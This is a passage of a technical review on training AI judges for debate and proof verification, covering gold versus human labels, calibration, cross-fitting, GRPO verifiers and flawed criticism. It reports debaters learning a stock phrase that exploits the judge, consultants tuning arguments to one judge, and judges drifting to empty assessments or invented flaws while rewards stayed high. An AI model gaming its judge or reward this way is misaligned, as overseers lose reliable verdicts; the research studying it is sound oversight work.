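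Whether the target puts the reasoning before or after the verdict may matter too. A judge that has learned to write human-style reasoning first must base its verdict on what it wrote, including any early mistakes. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used debates between a prosecution and a defence to train judges to decide whether an online video promotes a scam. Their target starts with the label, followed by a category, an explanation and citations, all of which count towards the loss. Mistakes in the explanation can't affect the label, because the judge writes the label first. These judges became far more accurate with training, so explanatory text in the target isn't always harmful. This evidence is indirect and only suggestive, since GPT-5.5 drafted the explanations and people checked them, and there was no comparison with a judge trained on labels alone.

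Two further experiments would help to separate these causes. A researcher could train a judge on the same human reasoning with the letter placed first. If its accuracy recovered, the fault would probably lie in having to write such reasoning before ruling. The researcher could also train a judge on reasoning that the model itself had produced and that ended in the right letter. If only this judge recovered, Khan and colleagues' explanation would gain support. (Reinforcement learning takes the second idea further by rewarding whatever written reasoning leads to correct verdicts.)

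Gold letters have a drawback of their own, because the transcript doesn't always support the correct answer. In roughly 8% of the debates that Khan and colleagues' human judges read, the verdict was wrong and the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations poorly. A careful reader of such a debate might reasonably favour the wrong answer, but training on gold letters still penalises the judge for choosing it. If nothing in the quotations justifies the right answer, the judge can reduce its loss on that debate only by memorising it or by using some other feature of the text. Human verdicts, by contrast, often follow the evidence in the transcript, even when that evidence points to the wrong answer about the story.

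### Human verdicts and calibration

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts. They wanted to use the judge's confidence as a reward for training debaters, but GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked for a probability. It also agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defend the right answer only half the time.

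To correct both faults, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. The speakers were people in some transcripts and GPT-4-Turbo in others. Each training target consisted of the human judge's choice and confidence, from 50% to 100%. They estimate that about 10% of the choices were wrong.

The trained judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts, in both debate and consultancy. The best-calibrated measure of its confidence was the probability it gave to the chosen debater's name as the next word of its verdict, rather than the percentage it wrote. Before training, these probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, but afterwards they spread out and tracked how often the judge was right. The loss function probably explains this change. If people faced with similar transcripts choose Debater A seven times in ten, the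 model's loss is lowest when it gives that name a probability of 70%.

It may seem strange that a judge can learn well from labels of which a tenth are wrong. Suppose that answer A is right with probability p, given what the transcript shows, and that people mislabel a share e of debates at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

q = e + (1 − 2e) × p

When e is 0.1, a p of 0.95 becomes a q of 0.86, and a p of 0.6 becomes 0.58. Random errors slow the learning down and make the judge somewhat less confident, but they don't change which answer it chooses, because q is above one half whenever p is.

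Systematic errors in the training labels, the kind that UK AISI's safety case has to rule out, carry over to the judge. Gold labels would correct these errors, provided that the transcript contains evidence of the mistake. But gold labels don't include a confidence level, and they don't exist for the questions on which developers most want to use debate.

### How much accuracy training adds

The clearest measurement on hidden texts comes from Radhakrishnan (2023), *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which trained a judge and its debaters together, starting from versions of Anthropic's Claude 2. For each question drawn from a training set of 1,586, the debater model wrote one speech for each answer without seeing the other speech. Reinforcement learning then rewarded speeches that moved the judge towards the answer they defended. On a random share of the questions, the judge was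 also trained towards the correct answer's letter. A blind judge was trained on the same letters without seeing any speeches.

On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% at the start to 74.7% after 25 training steps and 77.7% after 50. The blind judge scored 67.2%, 66.0% and 67.0% at the same points. For each version of the judge, Radhakrishnan pooled the results across all the debaters, so the rise should reflect better judging rather than better speeches.

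The judge's improvement must come from the speeches, because the blind judge's scores stayed flat. If the judge had merely learned a pattern in the options, such as the more detailed one tending to be right, a blind judge trained on the same letters would have learned it too. The speeches' style could have helped as well as their evidence. The blind judge started 17 points above chance, whereas Khan and colleagues' blind model judge scored 48%. The Anthropic set included magazine journalism as well as invented stories, which gives a judge more chance to use general knowledge.

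A gain of 4.6 points on 500 questions amounts to 23 more correct verdicts. For a single accuracy p measured on n questions, the standard error is

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard errors are 2.0 points for 73.1% and 1.9 points for 77.7%. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference would be 2.7 points, and a 95% interval for the gain would run from about −1 to 10 points. That interval includes zero, so on this calculation training may have had no effect.

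But both versions of the judge ruled on the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. What matters then is how often they differ:

standard error of the gain = √[(d − g²) / n]

Here g is the gain, and d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two versions is right. Radhakrishnan does not report d. The standard error is 1.4 points if d is 10% and 2.0 points if d is 20%. The gain is statistically significant at the 5% level if d is below about 28%, and d is probably below that because training moved the overall score by less than 5 points. Pooling several debates per question reduces the error further. The judge probably improved, but how much it improved is less certain, because with d at 20% the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 8 points. The rise of 1.6 points over the first 25 steps is too small to interpret.

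The same approach works when the debaters have no hidden text. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. They cut each question's ten options to two: the correct answer and the wrong answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked as most plausible. They fine-tuned each judge on 500 three-turn debates with the correct answers attached, and trained a blind judge on the same 500 questions without the debates. They tested the judges on 1,000 other questions, showing every debate in both orders.

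The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the last column, GPT-4o wrote four versions of each speech, and another copy of GPT-4o picked the best.

| Judge's base model | Trained blind judge | Debates between copies of the judge's base model | Debates between copies of GPT-4o | GPT-4o, best of four speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.20 | 69.75 | 73.15 | 75.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.00 | 77.65 | 79.25 | 79.75 |
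| GPT-4o | 79.80 | 82.85 | – | – |

With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a difference is at most about 2 points. GPT-3.5's gain of 4 points from ordinary GPT-4o debates is therefore borderline significant. Its gain of 6 points from the best-of-four debates and GPT-4o mini's gains of 6 to 7 points are less likely to be due to chance. George and colleagues report that GPT-4o's improvement of 3 points is not significant.

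Even after training, GPT-3.5 gained only half a point from debates between copies of itself, so the speeches apparently have to contain something the judge lacks. In the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debates by a better model were not enough without training either. An untrained GPT-3.5 judge did not beat the trained blind judge with any of the debaters. This is the closest these experiments come to confirming Kenton and colleagues' suspicion that judges need practice in reading debates. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the blind judge had been trained for the format and the untrained judge had not.

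GPT-4o mini scored 79.75% after reading GPT-4o's debates, almost exactly what GPT-4o scored as a trained blind judge. However, the blind judges learned to answer without writing out any reasoning, whereas the debaters could reason in a private scratchpad before each reply after their opening statements. The similar scores therefore don't show that the debates passed on everything the stronger model knew. Part of the gain may come from reading worked solutions, and a single unopposed explanation might have produced that part too. Comparing the trained judges with judges trained on consultancies would show how much the opposition contributed.

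### What the transcripts give away

Transcripts of debates with human judges can contain clues that a model won't have when it judges alone. For example, a human judge's comments can reveal the coming verdict, so Khan and colleagues removed the judge's last question from their fine-tuning data. A model trained on the full transcripts could have scored well by copying the human judge's opinion, which was usually right, but it would then have judged poorly in debates without a human judge.

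They did not say whether they also removed the judge's earlier comments, as they had when using the debates as examples in a prompt. Deleting the comments may not be enough, because a debater's reply to a doubt the judge raised can still show what the judge was thinking. The safest transcripts for training come from debates in which nobody intervened.

The opposite problem arises when the label reflects text that the judge model never sees. Arnesen and colleagues wanted to cover many different questions without filling their data with speeches by GPT-4-Turbo, so they kept only the opening speech from each of that model's consultancies. But the only labels available were verdicts that human judges had given after the third speech. A label may therefore depend on a quotation from a later speech, which the model can't learn to recognise. The researchers defend the choice by pointing out that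 judges in earlier experiments did no better after three rounds than after one.

Stories can also leak from the training set into the test set. Some of Michael and colleagues' debates used questions from the part of QuALITY that researchers normally keep for testing. Arnesen and colleagues therefore dropped every test question that appeared in the training transcripts or shared a story with one that did, which left 433. Radhakrishnan instead picked 500 questions at random. QuALITY has several questions for each text, so many of the texts in that test had probably come up in training. The blind judge is only a partial safeguard because it never read the speeches, so it could not learn the plots from them. Computing the loss on a single letter does little to encourage a judge to memorise plots, but splitting the data by story would rule out this kind of leakage.

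Debates written for training can give away the correct answer through style. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading speeches from scratch, while the speeches for the correct side came from the reasoned explanations in the dataset. If those explanations had been left unchanged, the judge could have learned to trust whichever side sounded less like advocacy. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 rewrite them as speeches in a similar style, without adding facts. The prompts also assign each debater a side without revealing whether that side is correct.

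### Debaters that differ from those in training

A judge learns what a winning case looks like from a particular set of debaters, and what it learns may not apply to others. In early runs at Anthropic, before Radhakrishnan trained the judge as well, the debater learned a turn of phrase that the judge favoured. When defending the wrong answer, it would grant that the other choice seemed correct at first glance, then claim that a closer look supported its own. The phrase works equally well for any answer, so it gives a judge no evidence about which one is correct. The problem disappeared once the judge was also trained on the letters of the correct answers during the same run, because each mistake the phrase caused then produced a correction.

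Arnesen and colleagues instead kept their judge fixed and trained the debaters, which were versions of the much smaller Llama-3-8B. The judge never trained on transcripts from these debaters, but it was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before it was trained to win. The trained debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words, which is probably part of the reason, since judges who can't read the story benefit most from quotations.

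This gain is about as large as Radhakrishnan's gain from training the judge. A team that trains both the judge and the debaters and reports only one final accuracy can't tell which of them improved, unless it tests each version of the judge on the same debates. But better debaters don't always help. Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between their strength and the judge's accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million for the 4-point difference. A simple comparison on 433 questions could not produce a p-value that small. Four per cent of 433 is about 17 questions, and even if the better debaters had corrected 17 verdicts and spoiled none, the p-value would be about 0.00002. The test presumably counts several debates on each question, and debates on the same question are not fully independent. The direction of the effect is credible, but less certain than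 the p-value implies.

In consultancy, the trained judge did worse with unfamiliar consultants. It had been trained on consultants that were either people or GPT-4-Turbo, and its calibration evidently held only for that kind. It sided with Llama-3-8B just 36% of the time before that model was trained to persuade it, when the correct rate is 50%. The untrained judge had erred in the other direction, siding with its own consultants 72% of the time. Further training of the consultant raised the trained judge's rate to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

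The consultants also seem to have learned arguments that worked mainly on the judge they trained against. Arnesen and colleagues showed the same speeches to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. For debaters at different stages of training, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, which suggests that the debaters had become more convincing in general. For consultants, the correlation was 0.51.

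Training on a wider range of debaters has not always worked. When George and colleagues trained judges on debates by models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the judges did no better than the blind baseline. They presume that the judge learned to ignore the speeches, which would make sense if many of the debaters had no more knowledge than the judge. Arnesen and colleagues mixed human and GPT-4-Turbo speakers without this problem, probably because their judge couldn't see the story being debated, so even a weak debater could show it a new passage.

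The judge's accuracy in George and colleagues' experiment also rose with the debaters' skill. A reader objected that the judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates, so the weaker debaters were also less familiar to it, and it may have been most accurate on debates like those it had trained on. The researchers replied that an untrained judge ranks the debaters in roughly the same way. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how much of the trained judge's accuracy depends on familiarity.

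### Cross-fitting

A less obvious mismatch arises when a developer first trains the debaters on the same questions that will later train the judge. Because the debaters have practised on those questions, they will argue them better than new ones. The judge will then have learned from debates that are better argued than the ones it has to decide.

An example with invented numbers shows the harm. Suppose that a debater defending the right answer finds a decisive quotation 90% of the time for a story it trained on, but only 65% of the time for a new story. A debater defending the wrong answer finds something that looks decisive 30% of the time in either case. In the training debates, a debater with no decisive quotation is wrong with probability 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), or 87.5%. On new stories, the probability is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.35), or 67%. A judge that learned the first figure will be much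 too hard on honest debaters who fail to find a decisive quotation in a new story.

Wang and colleagues avoid this with cross-fitting, a technique that keeps each example away from the model that produces training data about it. They had 5,290 training videos and proceeded as follows:

1. They split the videos into two halves, A and B, with a similar mix of categories and sources in each.
2. They trained one debater on half A and another on half B.
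3. The debater trained on A then argued about the videos in B, and the debater trained on B argued about those in A. Every video now had a debate by a model that had never trained on it.
4. They trained the judge on these debates, together with debates written by GPT-5.5 and, for a quarter of the videos, examples with no debate at all.
5. They trained a final debater on all the videos, for use with new ones.

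The extra training time is modest, because training two debaters on half the data each takes about as long as training one on all of it. The final debater is trained on twice as many videos as the two that argued before the judge in training, which leaves a small mismatch. For debates about hidden stories, the data should be split by story so that no debater argues about a text it was trained on.

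Before the judge reads a debate, a program checks that each quotation appears in the video's title, description or speech, and that each image cited exists. Unlike judges who can't read the story being debated, this judge also sees the evidence itself, twelve frames and the accompanying text, so the debate can only help it interpret what it already has.

The test set had 1,324 videos, including 543 ordinary videos with features that can make them look like scams, such as a gift-card giveaway. The table compares judges trained on debates with judges trained on the same videos without debates, for two underlying models. The last two columns show how often a misleading argument overturned a correct verdict. All figures are percentages.

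| Model | Judge's training | Accuracy | Scam-like ordinary videos wrongly flagged | Overturned by one misleading speech | Overturned when the other side replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | Without debates | 92.7 | 7.6 | 12.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | With debates | 93.4 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| GLM-4.1V (9B) | Without debates | 92.9 | 5.9 | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| GLM-4.1V (9B) | With debates | 94.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.2 |

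Before any training, the two models were right 82.3% and 83.8% of the time, so ordinary fine-tuning on the videos accounts for most of the improvement. Training on debates added only 0.7 points for Qwen3-VL and 1.5 for GLM-4.1V. Qwen3-VL wrongly flagged about 17 fewer ordinary videos but missed about 9 more scams. With changes that large in both directions, a net gain of about 8 correct verdicts could easily be chance. GLM-4.1V's 20 additional correct verdicts are better evidence that training on debates helps.

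The Qwen3-VL judge was still right 93.3% of the time without a debate at test time, although it wrongly flagged 6.1% of the scam-like ordinary videos, compared with 4.4% when it had one. Training on opposing cases may have taught it what to look for in a video. It also trained on several versions of each video, with different debates attached, so some of the benefit could come from the extra training.

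Training on debates has a larger effect on resistance to bad arguments. The judge trained on the answers without debates was more accurate than the untrained Qwen3-VL, but a single misleading speech overturned its correct verdicts more often, in 12.9% of cases compared with 8.5%. Training on debates reduced this to 2.2%. However, GPT-5.5 wrote the misleading speeches for both training and testing, with the same instructions, so the debate-trained judges had practised on this kind of speech. Misleading speeches by a different author might still persuade them.

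Wang and colleagues did not train a judge on debates without cross-fitting, so we can't tell from their results how much cross-fitting contributed. The reason to use it is the statistical argument about debaters that have already seen the questions.

Cross-fitting also assumes that the debater stops learning once the judge is ready. If the debater keeps training against that judge, it can learn ways to exploit the judge that appear in no earlier transcript, like the phrase that won debates at Anthropic. Radhakrishnan's solution was to keep correcting the judge during the same run. That requires gold labels for at least some of the questions the debaters are currently arguing about, and no such labels exist for questions that nobody can answer reliably.

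## Training a judge to check each step before its verdict

Khan and colleagues' judge became less accurate when it was trained to copy people's reasoning, and a judge trained only on letters gets no practice in written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the judge instead writes its own assessment of an argument, and training makes assessments that end in the right verdict more likely. The developer still needs arguments with known labels, but doesn't have to provide examples of good checking.

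### How the training works

Most of the judges described below learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each argument in the training set, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The judge writes several assessments of the same argument, for example eight, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program reads the verdict at the end of each assessment and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
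3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group:

   advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

4. An update to the weights makes every word of an assessment with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of one with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from the original model keep the judge from changing too quickly.

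If six of the eight verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each assessment with a right verdict gets an advantage of 0.58 and each one with a wrong verdict gets −1.73. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the judge learns only from arguments on which its verdict varies.

The algorithm doesn't identify which sentence of an assessment led to the right verdict. Over thousands of arguments, useful checks should appear more often in rewarded assessments than in unrewarded ones. But when there are only two possible verdicts, a guess earns the reward half the time, and the update then makes the judge more likely to repeat whatever it wrote before guessing.

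Researchers have trained models to check solutions, usually called verifiers, since at least 2021. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, trace verifiers trained on outcomes to Cobbe and colleagues (2021), who scored whole solutions to word problems. Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label about 800,000 individual steps in solutions, creating a dataset called PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned verification into text generation, so that a verifier could write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers could then use reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning.

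### Judges that compare two responses

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges to pick the better of two responses, using 22,000 pairs that needed no human labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, a model wrote both responses, and the worse one reached a wrong answer. The other 17,000 pairs came from ordinary user requests. To make the worse response, a model altered the request and answered the altered version. The response labelled better in those pairs is therefore the one that fits the original request, which isn't necessarily the more truthful one.

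The table shows results, in per cent, for judges built on two Llama models. Random picks would score 25% under JudgeBench's strict two-order rule. PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs from mathematics, science, coding and similar tests. It shows each pair in only one order, so random picks would score 50%.

| Judge | JudgeBench, 8B | JudgeBench, 70B | PPE Correctness, 8B | PPE Correctness, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
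| Untrained Llama | 32.3 | 48.6 | 54.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 30.5 | 46.0 | 58.4 | 71.1 |
| EvalPlanner | 30.2 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 70.2 |
| J1 | 42.0 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 72.9 |

EvalPlanner is the fairest comparison for J1 because both learned from the same pairs. EvalPlanner's developers used direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to prefer one of two assessments it has already written. J1 instead keeps writing new assessments as it improves. With this method, the smaller J1 judge gave about 41 more correct verdicts than EvalPlanner on JudgeBench, out of 350. The larger one gave only 12 more, a difference that could be chance.

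The second row is relevant to Khan and colleagues' view that a judge should learn from its own reasoning. Those Llama models learned from 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and did slightly worse on JudgeBench than Llama without this training. However, the examples covered general problem-solving rather than judging. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *ProofVerifier*, training a judge of mathematical proofs to imitate other models' assessments in cases where those models agreed on the verdict. The judge's reasoning got worse, probably because it picked up the other models' mannerisms, so the researchers skipped imitation and started with reinforcement learning.

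Whitehouse and colleagues also changed the reward to reduce position bias. In one version, J1 earned the reward only if it chose the right response in both orders. This also makes guessing less rewarding, because two independent guesses would both be right only a quarter of the time. The smaller judge's JudgeBench score rose from 42.0% to 45.4%. It did better still when trained on the same pairs to score each response separately. It then gave the right response the higher score 57.7% of the time, although the untrained model already did so 46.3% of the time in this format.

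After training, J1 often lists criteria, works out a reference answer, and compares the two responses with it. J1 may therefore have become better at solving the questions as well as at judging. Some models that already reasoned at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, outscored J1 on JudgeBench without being trained as judges.

### Grading whole proofs

A model can't judge a proof by comparing final answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to judge proofs. The researchers observed that models rewarded for correct final answers often call proofs valid despite obvious logical flaws.

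Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, one with minor errors or omitted details earned 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap earned 0. The judge had to summarise any problems it found and then give a score. Its reward was

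reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|)

where the format term is 1 if the judge followed the required layout and 0 otherwise. The reward for a near miss is larger than for a bad one, which suits partial credit. But it also gives a cautious judge an easy option, since a score of 0.5 always earns at least half the reward.

These grades, unlike a label on the final answer, would reward a judge for rejecting the lucky derivation of 17 × 24 = 408, because an expert marking the working would score it low. However, a single score doesn't show where the errors are.

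The evidence about the grader's accuracy is mostly indirect. The final DeepSeek model wrote and graded its own proofs, and experts then marked those it rated highest. The experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks. This suggests that the model can recognise a sound proof, but doesn't show how often it accepts flawed ones.

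Yang and colleagues measured a judge more directly. They had models write proofs of competition problems in several ways, such as solving the problem independently, rephrasing a published solution, or filling in steps removed from one. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave a total of five verdicts on each proof. The researchers kept only the proofs on which all five verdicts agreed.

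People then checked samples from each combination of problem source, writing method and model. The researchers discarded 12 of the 30 combinations because the human and model verdicts agreed too rarely, and agreement averaged 94.3% in the rest. After they added published solutions, students' work and some deliberately empty proofs, the training set had 20,904 proofs. The checking took under 100 hours, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more for labelling every proof by hand. A drawback of the unanimity rule is that it removes the machine-written proofs that are hardest for models to judge.

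The judge wrote an assessment, but only its verdict determined the reward. On 238 proofs labelled by people, training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score from 71.6% to 76.8% and the 32-billion-parameter judge's from 72.5% to 82.4%. Accepting every proof would have scored 59%. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had helped label the training data, each scored about 75%. The larger trained judge could outscore them because its training labels were unanimous verdicts, which are more reliable than a single verdict from one of the models.

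Yang and colleagues also report the smaller judge's accuracy on three types of error, and these figures imply that training made it stricter with flawed proofs. It rejected about 44% of them before training and 57% afterwards, while still accepting about 90% of the sound ones. Even after training, it missed more than four in ten flawed proofs.

Rewarding only the verdict also made the training unstable. Early on, the judge accepted proofs readily, and its acceptances were much shorter than its rejections, which had to explain a flaw. GRPO usually gives each assessment the same total weight, whatever its length, so each word of a 200-word acceptance has 20 times the weight of each word of a 4,000-word rejection. The judge drifted towards very short or nearly empty assessments, while its rewards still looked good. When every word had equal weight instead, long assessments dominated the updates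 and the judge became repetitive.

Yang and colleagues settled on a mixture of the two weightings:

weight of each word = 0.6 × 1/(G × L) + 0.4 × 1/T

Here G is the number of assessments in the group, L is the length of the assessment, and T is the total length of all the assessments. A second model also cancelled the reward for any assessment that looped, broke off into irrelevant text or announced a verdict abruptly. These measures kept training stable for more than 300 updates. The need for them shows that rewarding correct verdicts isn't enough by itself to make a judge check an argument.

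### What labels on steps add

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained judges on labels for every step of a proof without paying anyone to write them. They used Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A Claude model wrote each proof as a series of ordinary sentences and paired every sentence with a formal version. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. If one failed, that step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect".

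A formal step can fail because of its syntax even when the mathematics is sound, so a second model read the error messages, tried once to repair any syntax errors, and sorted the remaining failures by cause. The researchers kept a proof only if it passed or if the model classed its first failure as mathematical. This left 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. They trained the judge only on the sentences and their labels, so it did not need Lean code as input.

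The judge labels each step and then gives an overall verdict. For a flawed proof, its reward is

reward = 0.7 × C × I + 0.3 × V

where C is the share of the correct steps that it labels correct, I is the share of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect, and V is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a sound proof, the judge earns the first 0.7 only by labelling every step correct. If its verdict contradicts its own step labels, it earns nothing.

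The failed derivation of 17 × 24 shows the effect. Its first step, 17 × 20 = 340, is correct, but its second, 17 × 4 = 78, is wrong, so the total of 418 also counts as wrong. The table compares the rewards four judges would receive.

| Step 1 (340) | Step 2 (78) | Step 3 (418) | Reward for steps and verdict | Reward for verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect | 1 | 1 |
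| Correct | Correct | Incorrect | 0.65 | 1 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | 0.30 | 1 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | 0 | 0 |

The first three judges all reject the derivation, so a reward for the verdict alone gives them the same score. But the third wrongly marks a sound step as flawed, and only the reward for steps penalises that error.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained several copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for the same number of updates on different data. They trained one copy to solve problems, rewarding correct final answers, and another on the human labels in PRM800K. The table compares the copies' scores on five tests with those of a current commercial model.

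| Model and training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for final answers | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, human step labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, Lean step labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
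| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted only | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |

LeanPRM-Bench gives a judge credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. ProcessBench and PRMBench test whether the judge finds the first error. The other two scores average a judge's accuracy on sound and flawed proofs and count unreadable output as wrong.

Training on final answers raised the model's accuracy at solving new problems from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its scores as a judge stayed level or fell. Solving and judging are therefore at least partly separate skills, even though models' overall scores for the two were similar on JudgeBench.

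The experiment doesn't settle how much the step labels contributed. The solver was never trained to judge, and the main comparison includes no judge trained on the same proofs but rewarded only for its verdict. Yang and colleagues show that training on verdicts for whole proofs can improve a judge by 5 to 10 points. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also acknowledge that the advantage over the judge trained on PRM800K may come partly from training on proofs, since PRM800K consists of short solutions with final answers. That judge did better on ProcessBench, which contains the same kind of short solution.

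The gains also shrink when the judge has to choose among proofs. For each of 30 olympiad problems, judges picked one proof from a random set of 16. The judge trained with Lean labels picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the judge trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice. The judge trained on human labels accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only about 30% were correct.

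Labels from Lean require no human time, but some are wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine 30 steps from each of the two most common types of mathematical error, without telling it how the steps had been labelled. In each type, it considered 13 of the 30 sound. These were mostly good steps whose formal versions had failed for technical reasons that the second model had missed. If Opus 5 was right, training sometimes rewards a judge for finding flaws that don't exist. The method also works only where a program can check the steps, so it can't be used on most of the subjects people argue about.

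### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can reject a bad argument because of a flaw it made up. Shao and colleagues noticed that their first reward allowed this. If an expert gave a proof 0, the judge earned the full reward for also giving it 0, whether or not the problems it reported were real. Invented flaws don't affect a user who sees only the score, but they would mislead someone who relies on the criticism to correct the proof. A judge that invents flaws will also eventually reject sound work.

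Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often correct verdicts came with flawed criticism. The judges chose between two responses to everyday requests, and the researchers compared the judges' main criticisms with those that people had written. Among correct verdicts, the criticism was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. When models solved mathematics problems, they rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because a lucky guess is unlikely when there are many possible answers.

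Those percentages include cases where the judge didn't invent a flaw. In one example, the judge preferred the better of two accounts of the French Revolution for its structure and called both accurate, missing historical errors that a person had noticed in the other. A sound criticism that the person didn't mention would also count against the judge. To test the measure, the researchers labelled 49 criticisms by hand, and the measure matched their labels on 45.

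Other work suggests that missed flaws are the more common problem. *CriticEval* (2024) found that overlooking errors was the most frequent failure in models' feedback on single responses. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that longer criticisms of code cover more problems but are also more likely to include invented flaws and trivial complaints. Training a judge to find more errors may therefore also lead it to invent more.

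People make invalid criticisms too, and an error rate of about a quarter is not unusual. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people looked for faults in answers that others had written to mislead them. The writers of those answers considered 73% of the criticisms valid. When a model suggested possible criticisms, the share was 71%, but people made about 50% more valid criticisms.

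People can't reliably catch a judge's mistakes by reading its explanation, because an explanation can be consistent with the verdict and still be wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) examined the explanations that judges gave for wrong verdicts. From the explanation alone, human readers inferred the judge's wrong verdict in 87% of cases and the correct verdict in 2%.

Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's criticism worse. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split human explanations into separate reasons and counted how many of them a judge also gave. The judge gave 25% of them before training with a reward for the verdict and 21% after. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The judge had stopped doing the harder checks and relied on easier cues that earned almost the same reward.

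The researchers then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons:

score for reasons = (sum of the precision at each matching reason) / (number of human reasons)

The precision at a given reason is the share of the judge's reasons up to that point that match a human one. If a person gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. With this reward, the judge gave 37% of the human reasons, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Its verdicts also improved on questions from outside the training data. On JudgeBench, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1%, compared with 70.0% for one trained on verdicts alone. (When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them.)

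This score rewards a judge for finding what a person found, but it doesn't necessarily penalise made-up complaints. In the example above, the judge could add one at the end of its list and still score 0.42. The method also requires written human explanations, which cost more than verdicts.

Wang, Wang and colleagues reduced the need for human-written criticisms by training a second model to predict how well a criticism would match a person's, and using its predictions where no human criticism existed. Across seven tests, their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged about 63.4% with this extra reward and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which doesn't match the scores it reports.) The extra reward made each training update take 26% longer.

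Shao and colleagues had experts read a sample of the judge's assessments and score them on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. They trained a second judge, which they call a meta-verifier, to predict these scores. They then continued training the first judge with the meta-verifier's score as an additional factor in the reward, so an assessment with the right grade but invented flaws earned little or nothing.

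On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades remained as accurate as before. Each assessment scores 0, 0.5 or 1, so the share with some fault fell from between 15% and 30% to between 4% and 8%. But the meta-verifier supplied both these scores and the reward, so the judge may partly have learned to produce assessments that the meta-verifier scores highly, and scores from experts would be stronger evidence.

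The approach relies on the same idea as debate: checking a specific objection is easier than finding one. This seems to hold only if the checker is capable. When Wang, Wang and colleagues simply asked models whether each of the 49 hand-labelled criticisms was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 36 correctly and GPT-5 mini judged 24 correctly. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier had the advantage of being trained on experts' scores.

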